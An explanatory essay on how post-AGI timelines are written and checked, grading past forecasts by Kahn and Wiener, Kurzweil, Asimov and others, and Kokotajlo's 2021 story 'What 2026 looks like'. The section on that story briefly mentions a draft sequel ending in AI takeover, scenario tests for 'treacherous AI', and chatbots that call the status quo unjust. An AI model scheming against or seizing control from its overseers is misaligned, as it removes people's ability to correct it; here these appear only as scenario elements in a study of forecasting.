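# Timelines of life after artificial general intelligence: how they are written, what they assume, and how they are checked

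## What a post-AGI timeline is and how one is written

A post-AGI timeline is a dated account of what happens to medicine, work and everyday life once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence, a later stage, is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Futurists were already publishing lists of expected inventions in 1967, before these terms were in use. More recent timelines come from AI researchers, company heads, economists and forecasters.

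Neither definition is settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI in nearly the same words but also lists seven other definitions, which range from the mental versatility of a well-educated adult to a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Two writers who expect exactly the same events can therefore date AGI years apart. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, rather than just any single expert.

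### Scenario, forecast and timeline

A scenario is a connected account of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. A forecast is a claim about a future event or quantity, stated with a probability or a range, that someone can later judge true or false. A timeline is a scenario whose events carry dates. Here is one invented idea, about visits to the doctor, in each form:

- Scenario: after AGI, an AI system takes the first consultation in most clinics. Waiting lists shrink, doctors spend their days on examinations and procedures, and fewer students train as general practitioners.
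- Forecast: there is a 30% chance that in 2034 AI systems conduct more than half of first consultations in England with no clinician present, according to the health service's own statistics.
- Timeline: in 2029 a system matches general practitioners in a large trial. In 2031 the regulator licenses it for unsupervised use. By 2034 it takes most first consultations, and in 2036 two medical schools merge for want of applicants.

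The scenario was only presented as possible, so nothing that happens in 2034 could refute it. The forecast will turn out true or false, but judging a forecaster takes many more predictions than one miss at 30%. The timeline's dates make it look like a series of forecasts, but without probabilities a reader can't tell whether the author would bet on 2034 at even odds or just thought it the most likely single year.

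*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, has shaped much of the recent debate. It explains in a footnote that its story shows roughly their mode, the single most likely course, and that their median date for AGI, the date by which they give it even odds of arriving, is somewhat later. The median falls later than the mode when a forecaster sees many ways for things to run late and few for them to run early. Readers who take the dates in the story for medians will think the forecasters expected AGI sooner than they did.

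### Capability, deployment, change in society

The writer of a timeline also has to specify which event a date refers to, because "AGI arrives" could mean at least three different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products and workflows contain it; and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. In the example above, the first happens in 2029, the second between 2031 and 2034, and the third after that.

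The time between a technology's arrival and its widespread use or economic effects varies. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. So, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

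The best-known survey figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2047. For "full automation of labour", when the same holds for every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The 69-year difference may not measure how long the economy needs to catch up with the technology, although the RAND report does describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment.

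The questionnaire rules out that reading, because both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Both dates therefore belong to the capability stage, and they should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what explains it. Framing may be the cause. Respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they dated the automation of all jobs, and only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Framing also changed answers elsewhere in the survey. Researchers who estimated probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who named years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

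The 69-year difference seems to show how far a date can move when the wording changes but the event hardly does. Newer figures need to be read with the same care. Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but that date is for AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work such as wiring houses.

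### The steps of writing one

Most timelines follow similar steps, whether or not their writers name them: choose a trend, extend it, write one period at a time, work out the effects on society, check the result for consistency, and branch where things could go otherwise. An exercise sheet from The Curve, a conference in late 2024, gives a short version of this process. The sheet is unsigned, but *scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, a forum post by the organisers of a longer workshop, identifies it as the template for a simplified version of that workshop that they ran at The Curve.

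Participants get 35 minutes for the run-up to the first AGI and 40 minutes for what follows. They are asked for their honest best guess, in as much concrete detail as they can manage, and told that anything so specific will turn out to be inaccurate. The suggested definition of AGI is a system that is as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and also faster and cheaper, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

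The first question on the sheet is when AGI will be created, and a writer needs a trend to answer it. Genewein and colleagues, for example, combine three trends from the past decade. Each year, hardware improvements have multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5, investment in hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". If that growth continued for ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of ten billion.

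Uncertainty about the yearly growth rate compounds over time. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms. Using six instead of three doubles the yearly growth factor and makes the total after ten years 1,024 times larger. Effective compute is also not the same as ability. Skills grow exponentially if they are proportional to effective compute, but progress is slow if each new skill takes exponentially more of it. The trend doesn't show which is true, so the writer has to choose, and writers often give this choice much less space in the finished story than the trend.

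Writing one period at a time makes it harder to skip over how one situation leads to the next. The longer workshop used five stages between the present and superintelligence. Each stage has to start with who has the technology at the end of the previous one, who knows about it, and what they have already done in response. A writer who goes straight to 2040 can leave out what a government that knew about the technology in 2029 did over the next eleven years.

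Social effects come next, and they are harder to infer from the trend. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if growth in investment stopped, the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year, so that work costing a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand in ten years. They infer that the mental work present systems can do would become a cheap commodity, but add that predicting the effect on jobs requires further assumptions. Similarly, the price of a system determines whether a clinic could afford it, but not whether a regulator would license it, who would pay when it errs, or whether patients would tolerate it. The Curve sheet is weak on social effects. Its suggested questions cover topics from the theft of AI models and the release of products to geopolitics and the use of resources in space, but none is about jobs, health or daily life.

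Writers rely on one another to check their timelines for consistency. Kokotajlo (2021), announcing a workshop at the forecasting group AI Impacts, asked participants to write short future histories, criticize the implausible parts of one another's, revise and repeat. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The later workshop put people in groups of three and had them ask how their own expected date for superintelligence would change if a colleague's story came true up to a given stage. This is a good way to find out which events in a story matter. But when two of the people involved ran a modified version for a student group, they dropped those estimates and added formal predictions for seven AI benchmarks. They thought the exercise was better without the estimates but had too many benchmarks. Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback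 on the original workshop thought it was a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. This is evidence that the method helps people think, or at least that they enjoy it, but not that it makes their dates more accurate.

The last step is to branch the timeline on open questions, such as whether someone steals the first AGI, whether governments coordinate, and whether AGI leads to superintelligence. Three yes-or-no questions produce eight possible stories, and four produce sixteen. Authors pick two or three and publish them as a scenario set, so readers should ask why the rest were left out.

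### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Suppose a timeline makes ten claims, and each has a 90% chance of coming true given that all the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten come true is the product:

P(A₁ and A₂ … and A₁₀) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ | A₁ … A₉) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A story with ten steps will probably fail somewhere, even if each step is very likely. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole story has an 11% chance. For the whole story to have even odds, each step needs a chance of about 93%.

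The phrase "given the earlier ones" matters because events in a good scenario make later ones more likely, as cheap AI does for wide use of AI. Multiplying the stand-alone odds of such events gives a number that is too low. The 35% is also the chance of this particular story. Its ending is more likely, because AI systems could be taking most first consultations in 2034 even if the regulator acted in 2032 or never had to act.

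Readers tend to think, wrongly, that added detail makes a timeline more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single and outspoken, and had been a philosophy student much concerned with discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. People seem to judge by how well a description fits, and added detail can improve the fit even though fewer cases match it.

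Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist. They had a new group rate each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the same error on the rating scale.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran the experiment closest to timelines, questioning 115 participants, most of them working analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their geometric mean was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. Their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high,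 although both events together are less likely than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than how likely both are together, and that this higher figure then raises their answer.

On a charitable reading, no forecaster saw both versions of the question, so nobody contradicted himself, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a break in relations that the first group had overlooked. That seems partly right to me, because scenarios do bring neglected causes to mind. But a forecaster who notices a new cause should conclude that the outcome is likelier than he thought, and should still rate the full story as less likely than the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds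 on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating that probability.

They also note a bias towards plans that succeed. Success through a single chain of likely steps makes a better story than failure, which can happen in many ways, each improbable. For a post-AGI timeline, those might include a lawsuit, a shortage of chips or a change of government. Each is too unlikely to get its own chapter, but together they may well be the most likely reason for events to happen later than the timeline predicts.

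### How abruptly ability rises, and how fast people use it

Two assumptions carry most of the weight in these timelines. One concerns capability jumps, rises in AI ability much faster than the earlier trend. The other is adoption speed, how fast people, firms and institutions put an available capability to use. They correspond to what Sarma and colleagues call the takeoff and diffusion "cruxes", questions on which a different answer produces a different future. (A third crux, whether larger versions of present methods can reach AGI at all, bears more on when the story starts.)

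The usual mechanism for a jump is AI that does AI research, with better systems speeding up the research that produces the next ones. Part of this is already visible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and puts AI agent effort in OpenAI's research organisation at 5.7 workdays for every workday of human labour. These figures measure the work put in, and Anthropic's is self-reported. Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation may not bring faster results, because it may be needed just to maintain the present pace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the progress of 2018 to 2024 would be compressed into two years, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%.

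AI performance on ordinary work has so far improved smoothly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025, with little sign of abrupt jumps in ability within narrow groups of tasks. These results count against stories in which whole professions are automated suddenly. They are weaker evidence against a jump driven by automated research, because the period measured ended before the levels of automation reported in late 2026.

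Optimists argue that sufficiently capable AI systems would remove the obstacles to their own adoption by adapting to each workplace and solving the problems that slowed earlier technologies. Sceptics answer that licensing, liability, reorganisation and physical construction take time however capable the software is, and that sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply people use it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that present data can settle this, since rapid uptake and missing economic effects fit both views.

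Assumptions about how AI progresses and how quickly people adopt it can vary independently, and different combinations produce very different everyday lives. If capabilities jump inside the laboratories but adoption is slow, a system better than any doctor could exist in 2029 while patients in 2034 still receive the same care as before. Medicine could also change a great deal without a jump if progress is gradual but a decent system is in every clinic by 2029.

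## Kahn and Wiener in 1967, Kurzweil in 1999: predictions of daily life whose dates have passed

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted which technologies would exist by the year 2000, and in 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted how people would live in 2009 and 2019. Those dates have passed, and several people have graded the predictions one by one. The predictions for these years don't assume AGI, but like post-AGI timelines, they cover both what machines will be able to do and what people will do with them.

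### A hundred innovations by 2000

Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961. He and Wiener assembled their book *The Year 2000* from five years of the institute's work, as Muehlhauser recounts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. The entries are short phrases, such as "Pervasive business use of computers", and all have the same deadline, 2000.

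Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation on their list, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000. This was a low bar, since most inventions have at least one responsible supporter. But they added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates themselves.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded the list after the century ended. According to Muehlhauser, eight experts from industry and universities independently rated every entry on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". An entry counted as accurate if its average rating was at least as good as the second-best rating, which meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% of the entries met this standard.

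Three of the four best-rated predictions concerned work and the home: the business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses. The fourth was the use of lasers. The bottom four included two medical predictions, human hibernation for hours or days and for months or years, and one about work, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives an example of a miss from daily life. Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by then, but they did not spread as a forecast based only on capability would have predicted, because people did not want them.

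Albright also sorted the entries into nine fields, including health, transport, materials and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. He attributes this to computers already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Falling costs also allowed more people to experiment with the technology, which kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today.

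That advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Kay points out that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in new materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little. The other trends presumably looked sustained in 1966 too, and Albright knew in hindsight which of them had lasted.

Albright's overall figure seems fairly solid. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, wondered why it was so low and regraded the list. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Whether some of the near misses count may depend on how the entries were worded. Albright's panel agreed most about plain entries, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

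Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is the more serious problem. If they expected 90 to 95% of the list to come true, they were right about half as often as they thought. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which they meant that 90 to 95% of the entries each had a "great likelihood" of perhaps 65 to 90%. Even at the bottom of that range, about 58 of 90 entries should have come true, still well above 45.

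He prefers the harsher reading because Kahn and Wiener also published a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%, so they should have considered everything on the main list more likely than that. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list of a hundred "very likely" inventions.

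### Kurzweil's exponential curves

Kurzweil, an inventor, was already doing what Albright would later recommend. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that the basic measures of information technology, such as how much computation a dollar buys, grow exponentially and predictably. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) traces the curve for computation back to the automated US census of 1890, through two world wars and the Great Depression. He describes the growth as doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

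Kurzweil gives two reasons for expecting the curve to continue. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, which speeds up progress. And when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, researchers come under pressure to find a successor, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He started collecting this data to time his own inventions, because he believed most inventors fail by launching too early or too late. But the curve didn't show what companies would build with cheap computation or whether people would want it, so he had to guess.

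Kurzweil also applies the law to medicine, on the grounds that biology became an information technology once researchers could read the genome. The method looks much weaker here. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Luu, 2022), a critical review of well-known futurists, examines his 2001 claim that the human life span was growing by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual growth at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and attributes much of the worldwide figure to places that were catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the milestone from 2011 to 2029.

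Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains his predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, organised volunteers to grade both sets as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. For 2009, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports grades from nine volunteers for 172 predictions, and a separate set of grades from users of Youtopia, a volunteering site. For 2019, Armstrong divided the text into 105 statements, and 34 people returned 3,078 grades, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020).

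| Graded by | Year | Predictions | True or weakly true | Undecided or partly right | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers (Slashdot) | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

For 2019, the volunteers graded 12% of the predictions "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Different people graded the two years, so small differences between the results mean little, but Kurzweil did much worse over twenty years than over ten, with the share graded "false" or "weakly false" rising from 46% to 67%.

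### Why the scores for 2009 differ

Kurzweil's score for his own 2009 predictions is 44 points higher than the nine volunteers' score for the same year and the same book. Part of the difference arises because he gives himself credit for predictions that were late. He counts 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". He expected those 12 to come true within a year or two, and he says his predictions were for decades, not single years. On similar grounds, he defends his forecast of a 20-petaflop supercomputer (20 quadrillion operations per second) for 2009, since IBM was building one for 2012.

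Kurzweil argues that his critics thought such things were decades or centuries away, if they were possible at all, so an error of a few years leaves his vision of the future intact. That is a fair reply to critics who said "never", but it is little help to someone who had to decide in 1999 what to build for 2009. Even if the 12 late predictions are counted as misses, his score is still 78%, so lateness explains only a small part of the gap.

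His worked examples suggest that much of the rest comes from how he reads words like "common" and "typical". Kurzweil marks as correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence includes music players that people clip to their sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He gets close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and he expects processors with several cores to take the total past 12.

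Some predicted devices existed, but few people used them. Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones would be in common use by 2009. Translation apps for smartphones went on sale in the second half of that year, and he points to their popularity, though he concedes that how common they were is debatable. In the terms of the RAND report described earlier, he is defending a prediction about use with evidence that the capability existed.

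The volunteers could be wrong too. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that graders may not know the latest products and so mark real ones as missing. People also count predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but said local roads would remain mostly conventional. A volunteer reported marking the first claim false and the second true. Splitting the text this way gives Kurzweil credit for easy predictions, so it can't explain why the volunteers scored him lower.

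The two readings differ even more on the predictions for 2019. Kurzweil wrote that phone calls would "routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images" projected into the eyes by head-worn displays, so that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room. The volunteers who graded the predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) had instructions to judge whether a statement was true in 2019 and to ignore how trivial or specific it was. They marked this one false. In 2019, people made voice calls or video calls on flat screens.

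The prediction arguably deserves a better mark under the rules Kurzweil used in 2010. Headsets that showed three-dimensional images were on sale in 2019, and he had accepted a few military and Japanese head-mounted displays as proof that an earlier prediction, about images projected onto the eye, had come true. "Routinely" might then mean routinely among people who owned the equipment, though few readers in 1999 would have understood it that way.

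Predictions that give a number leave less room for generous readings of common words. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 the expected lifespan would be over one hundred. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with the latest US figure of 78.9, which was more than 21 years lower and followed three years of decline.

In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's post wrote that Kurzweil overestimated change in hardware and biology but did much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation, which had only recently become good. This is one reader's impression rather than a count, but it resembles Albright's finding that the 1967 predictions did well on computing but not on health.

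### Karnofsky and Luu on what the records show

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky tested this claim in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), using forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than correct forecasts, so he was not selecting people for having been right.

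Arb Research, a small research firm, did the grading for him in about eight weeks. It searched 475 files of the three authors' nonfiction, roughly a third of what they had written, and scored hundreds of predictions. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right on 44% of predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people already believed. On the difficult ones, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only one of 17 right. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

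Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting long-range predictions right, and that they look foolish mainly because they state their predictions too confidently. He thinks this describes Kahn and Wiener's record, and he places Kurzweil's somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He expects current forecasts about AI to do better, because the forecasters survey experts, write long reports and state probabilities. Even if these forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, he thinks they are reason enough to take seriously the possibility that this century could be the most important.

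Most of the three writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether things happened than of whether they happened on time.

Luu thinks futurists have a poor record. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored Patrick Dixon at 10% for accuracy, Kurzweil at 7% and Michio Kaku at 3%. Most of the others made predictions that were too vague, too few or too distant to score. He complains that futurists rely on one or two big ideas, extend exponential curves without understanding what drives them, and exaggerate the evidence to make it fit.

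Luu also accuses Karnofsky of rounding up by counting "weakly true" predictions as successes. Luu argues that a prediction, read as written, is false if it is anything less than "true". Applying that standard to the 2019 grades would halve Kurzweil's score, from 24% to 12%. This doesn't fully explain Luu's own figure of 7%, which comes from a different set of predictions, the list on Wikipedia. He also doesn't accept that stated probabilities make the newer forecasts sound if forecasters use the same old methods and add the probabilities at the end.

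Luu thinks people who know a subject in detail predict better. His examples are the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he scores at about 50%, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw in memos how the web browser would become a platform to rival Windows. Luu admits that he may have biased the comparison by picking these people from memory after the futurists on the list had done badly. Wise (1976), however, compared Americans' predictions with what happened in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject.

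Luu seems right to mark strictly when a prediction has a date that someone might plan around. But strict marking gives the same verdict to a device that arrives two years late and one that never arrives. Neither man has a baseline, a simple rival prediction to compare the scores with. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked ordinary engineers in 1967 which of the hundred innovations they expected, so 45% could be impressive or poor. Karnofsky concedes that "fine" is a judgment call.

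One comparison in Arb's data is directly relevant to predictions of daily life and needs no outside baseline. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals in Karnofsky's tables gives the scores for the second. Asimov was right on 73% of his predictions about capability and 32% of the rest, Clarke on 51% and 40%, and Heinlein on 41% and 19%. All three did better on capability, though the samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, with only 15 scored predictions about capability for Asimov. Wise also found that predictions made from 1890 to 1940 were significantly less accurate about technology's effects than about the technology itself.

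## "What 2026 Looks Like": a 2021 timeline that has run its course

On 6 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong. It tells an imagined history of AI for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kahn and Wiener had looked 33 years ahead, and Kurzweil ten and twenty, so Kokotajlo's story covered a shorter period, and it followed a single technology. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, was a year old, and ChatGPT was more than a year away. The story contains no AGI, but Kokotajlo wrote it as the first part of a longer story that would.

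### How he wrote it, and why it stops at 2026

Kokotajlo wrote the story for the AI Impacts workshop described earlier. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, asked what 2023 would then look like, and repeated this for each later year. He argued that most authors choose an ending and work backwards, which isn't how real events unfold. He also thought people discussed the future of AI too abstractly, in terms such as fast and slow takeoff, and that even the concrete stories lacked dates and numbers.

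Kokotajlo's standard for the story was that he knew of no equally detailed one that seemed clearly more plausible to him. A story can meet this standard and still be very unlikely. He admitted that he had made up a lot, and had sometimes kept an implausible event because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He wrote that critics who held this against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

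He originally meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", and said he was posting the first five years to get feedback. In a review he added after ChatGPT came out, he explained that his draft for 2027 had ended in an AI takeover, which he found difficult and confusing to write about, so he published the earlier years first. His median date for advanced AI had been about 2029, and he worried that readers who expected it decades later had accepted the published years without noticing where they led. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that OpenAI hired him about a year after the essay came out, which limited what he could say in public. The sequel, AI 2027, appeared only after he had left.

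### What happens in the story

| Year | Models and money | Chatbots and daily life | Propaganda and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Models that learn from images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete. | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them anyway. | Health campaigns use AI persuasion to reduce vaccine hesitancy. |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn it back within about a year. | Most new AI apps don't work yet. Self-driving cars still seem far off. | The AI risk community grows more worried, and almost half of it expects a point of no return by 2030. |
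| 2024 | Nobody trains a much bigger model. The chip shortage eases while the US and China fight over chips. | Hype fades and the number of chatbot users grows more slowly. | Political campaigns train models to shift opinion. Russia expands its online propaganda. |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts. Developers make models run longer, not bigger. | A million gamers join a website to play Diplomacy against AI. | Tests for treacherous AI give confusing results that fail to shock people. |
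| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work. A new chip shortage begins. World economic growth doesn't speed up. | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and many treat them as friends. | The internet splits into Western left, Western right, Chinese and Russian territories. |

Much of the technical story is about what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", systems in which several calls to a language model each do part of a job. If a user asks for a USB stick, one part interprets the request and hands it to a "smart buyer" part, which searches, compares prices and orders. In 2022 these systems are barely useful. In 2024 the models write notes to themselves as they work, but they drift off task and eventually produce gibberish. In 2025 developers start training a whole bureaucracy at once by rewarding it for good results, and by 2026 this has produced working assistants.

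The propaganda also develops in small steps. Websites already tested pairs of headlines to see which got more clicks. In the story, they go on to test opening paragraphs written by a language model, and then some train their models on polls that measure which content moves people towards a chosen opinion. Such systems are expensive, so small organisations adopt the big companies' systems, along with their built-in censorship. The Mormons respond by building a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet, with its own email, social network and payments.

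The 2026 entry ends with what Kokotajlo calls chatbot class consciousness. In the scenario, users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day and find flat denials boring, so companies end up with chatbots that describe pain and pleasure and call the status quo unjust. Kokotajlo leaves open whether the chatbots feel anything.

The story contains at least one apparent inconsistency. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, but in 2025 models are "trillions of parameters big already".

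### The 2025 grading

In February 2025 a reader graded the entries for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The published column totals are 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, not 35. The grader found 33 claims by hand, and a language model then found two more, both about 2022. If the grader added one of those to the 2022 row as partly correct and the other as wrong, but forgot to update the column totals, all the numbers fit. In that case, the 2022 score was seven out of seven before the two claims were added, and they lowered it to 78%.

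The share of correct claims falls as the story moves further from 2021, as one would expect when each year builds on the one before. But the samples are so small that one more correct claim in 2024 would have brought that year level with 2023. Most of the propaganda claims are also in the 2024 entry, so some of the decline may come from the topic rather than the distance in time.

The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and turned remarks such as "The hype is building" into predictions. The grader changed several scores after Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, commented on a first version, but Lifland did not check every score. The post gives the average correctness as 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the scores in the table average 1.34.

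People also disagree about whether individual predictions came true. The grader thought one of the three most impressive predictions was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) described the same prediction to Kokotajlo as a miss because companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. The grader also listed two worst misses, including the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, but a commenter replied that this prediction was "completely on the money".

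Claims with numbers were easier to settle. Kokotajlo had predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A commenter pointed out that the model the grader cited had used less than a tenth of that, and suggested xAI's Grok-2, at 3×10²⁵, as a better comparison. The grader corrected the entry.

### Grading with a language model

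The grader also tried to automate the work with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. A script split the essay into chunks and asked the model twice to find predictions, showing it its earlier finds the second time. The model returned 29, and the grader accepted 23. It merged separate claims, skipped passages, and gave a 2030 deadline to a claim about China and Taiwan from the 2024 entry, then graded that claim as if 2030 had already passed.

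o3-mini had no web access during the scoring, and its knowledge ended in October 2023, so the grader compared scores only for 2022 and 2023. The model's correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is poor. Based on the scores in the table, someone who marked all 19 claims for those years "ambiguous" without reading them would have been off by 0.74 on average, and someone who marked them all correct would have been off by 0.47. The grader still found the model's explanations generally convincing, and hoped that web search and a better procedure could cut the difference to about 0.2.

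### The entries for 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's best prediction for 2025 was probably the move from bigger models to models that run longer before they answer. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be after each technology. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself as it works out an answer, and several such models can check one another's work. He thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

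Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI agents would arrive, but he expected companies to create them by training language models on games, especially Diplomacy. Companies instead trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the story. Kokotajlo considers that a partial success because, as he recalls, it matched human players only if they didn't know it was an AI.

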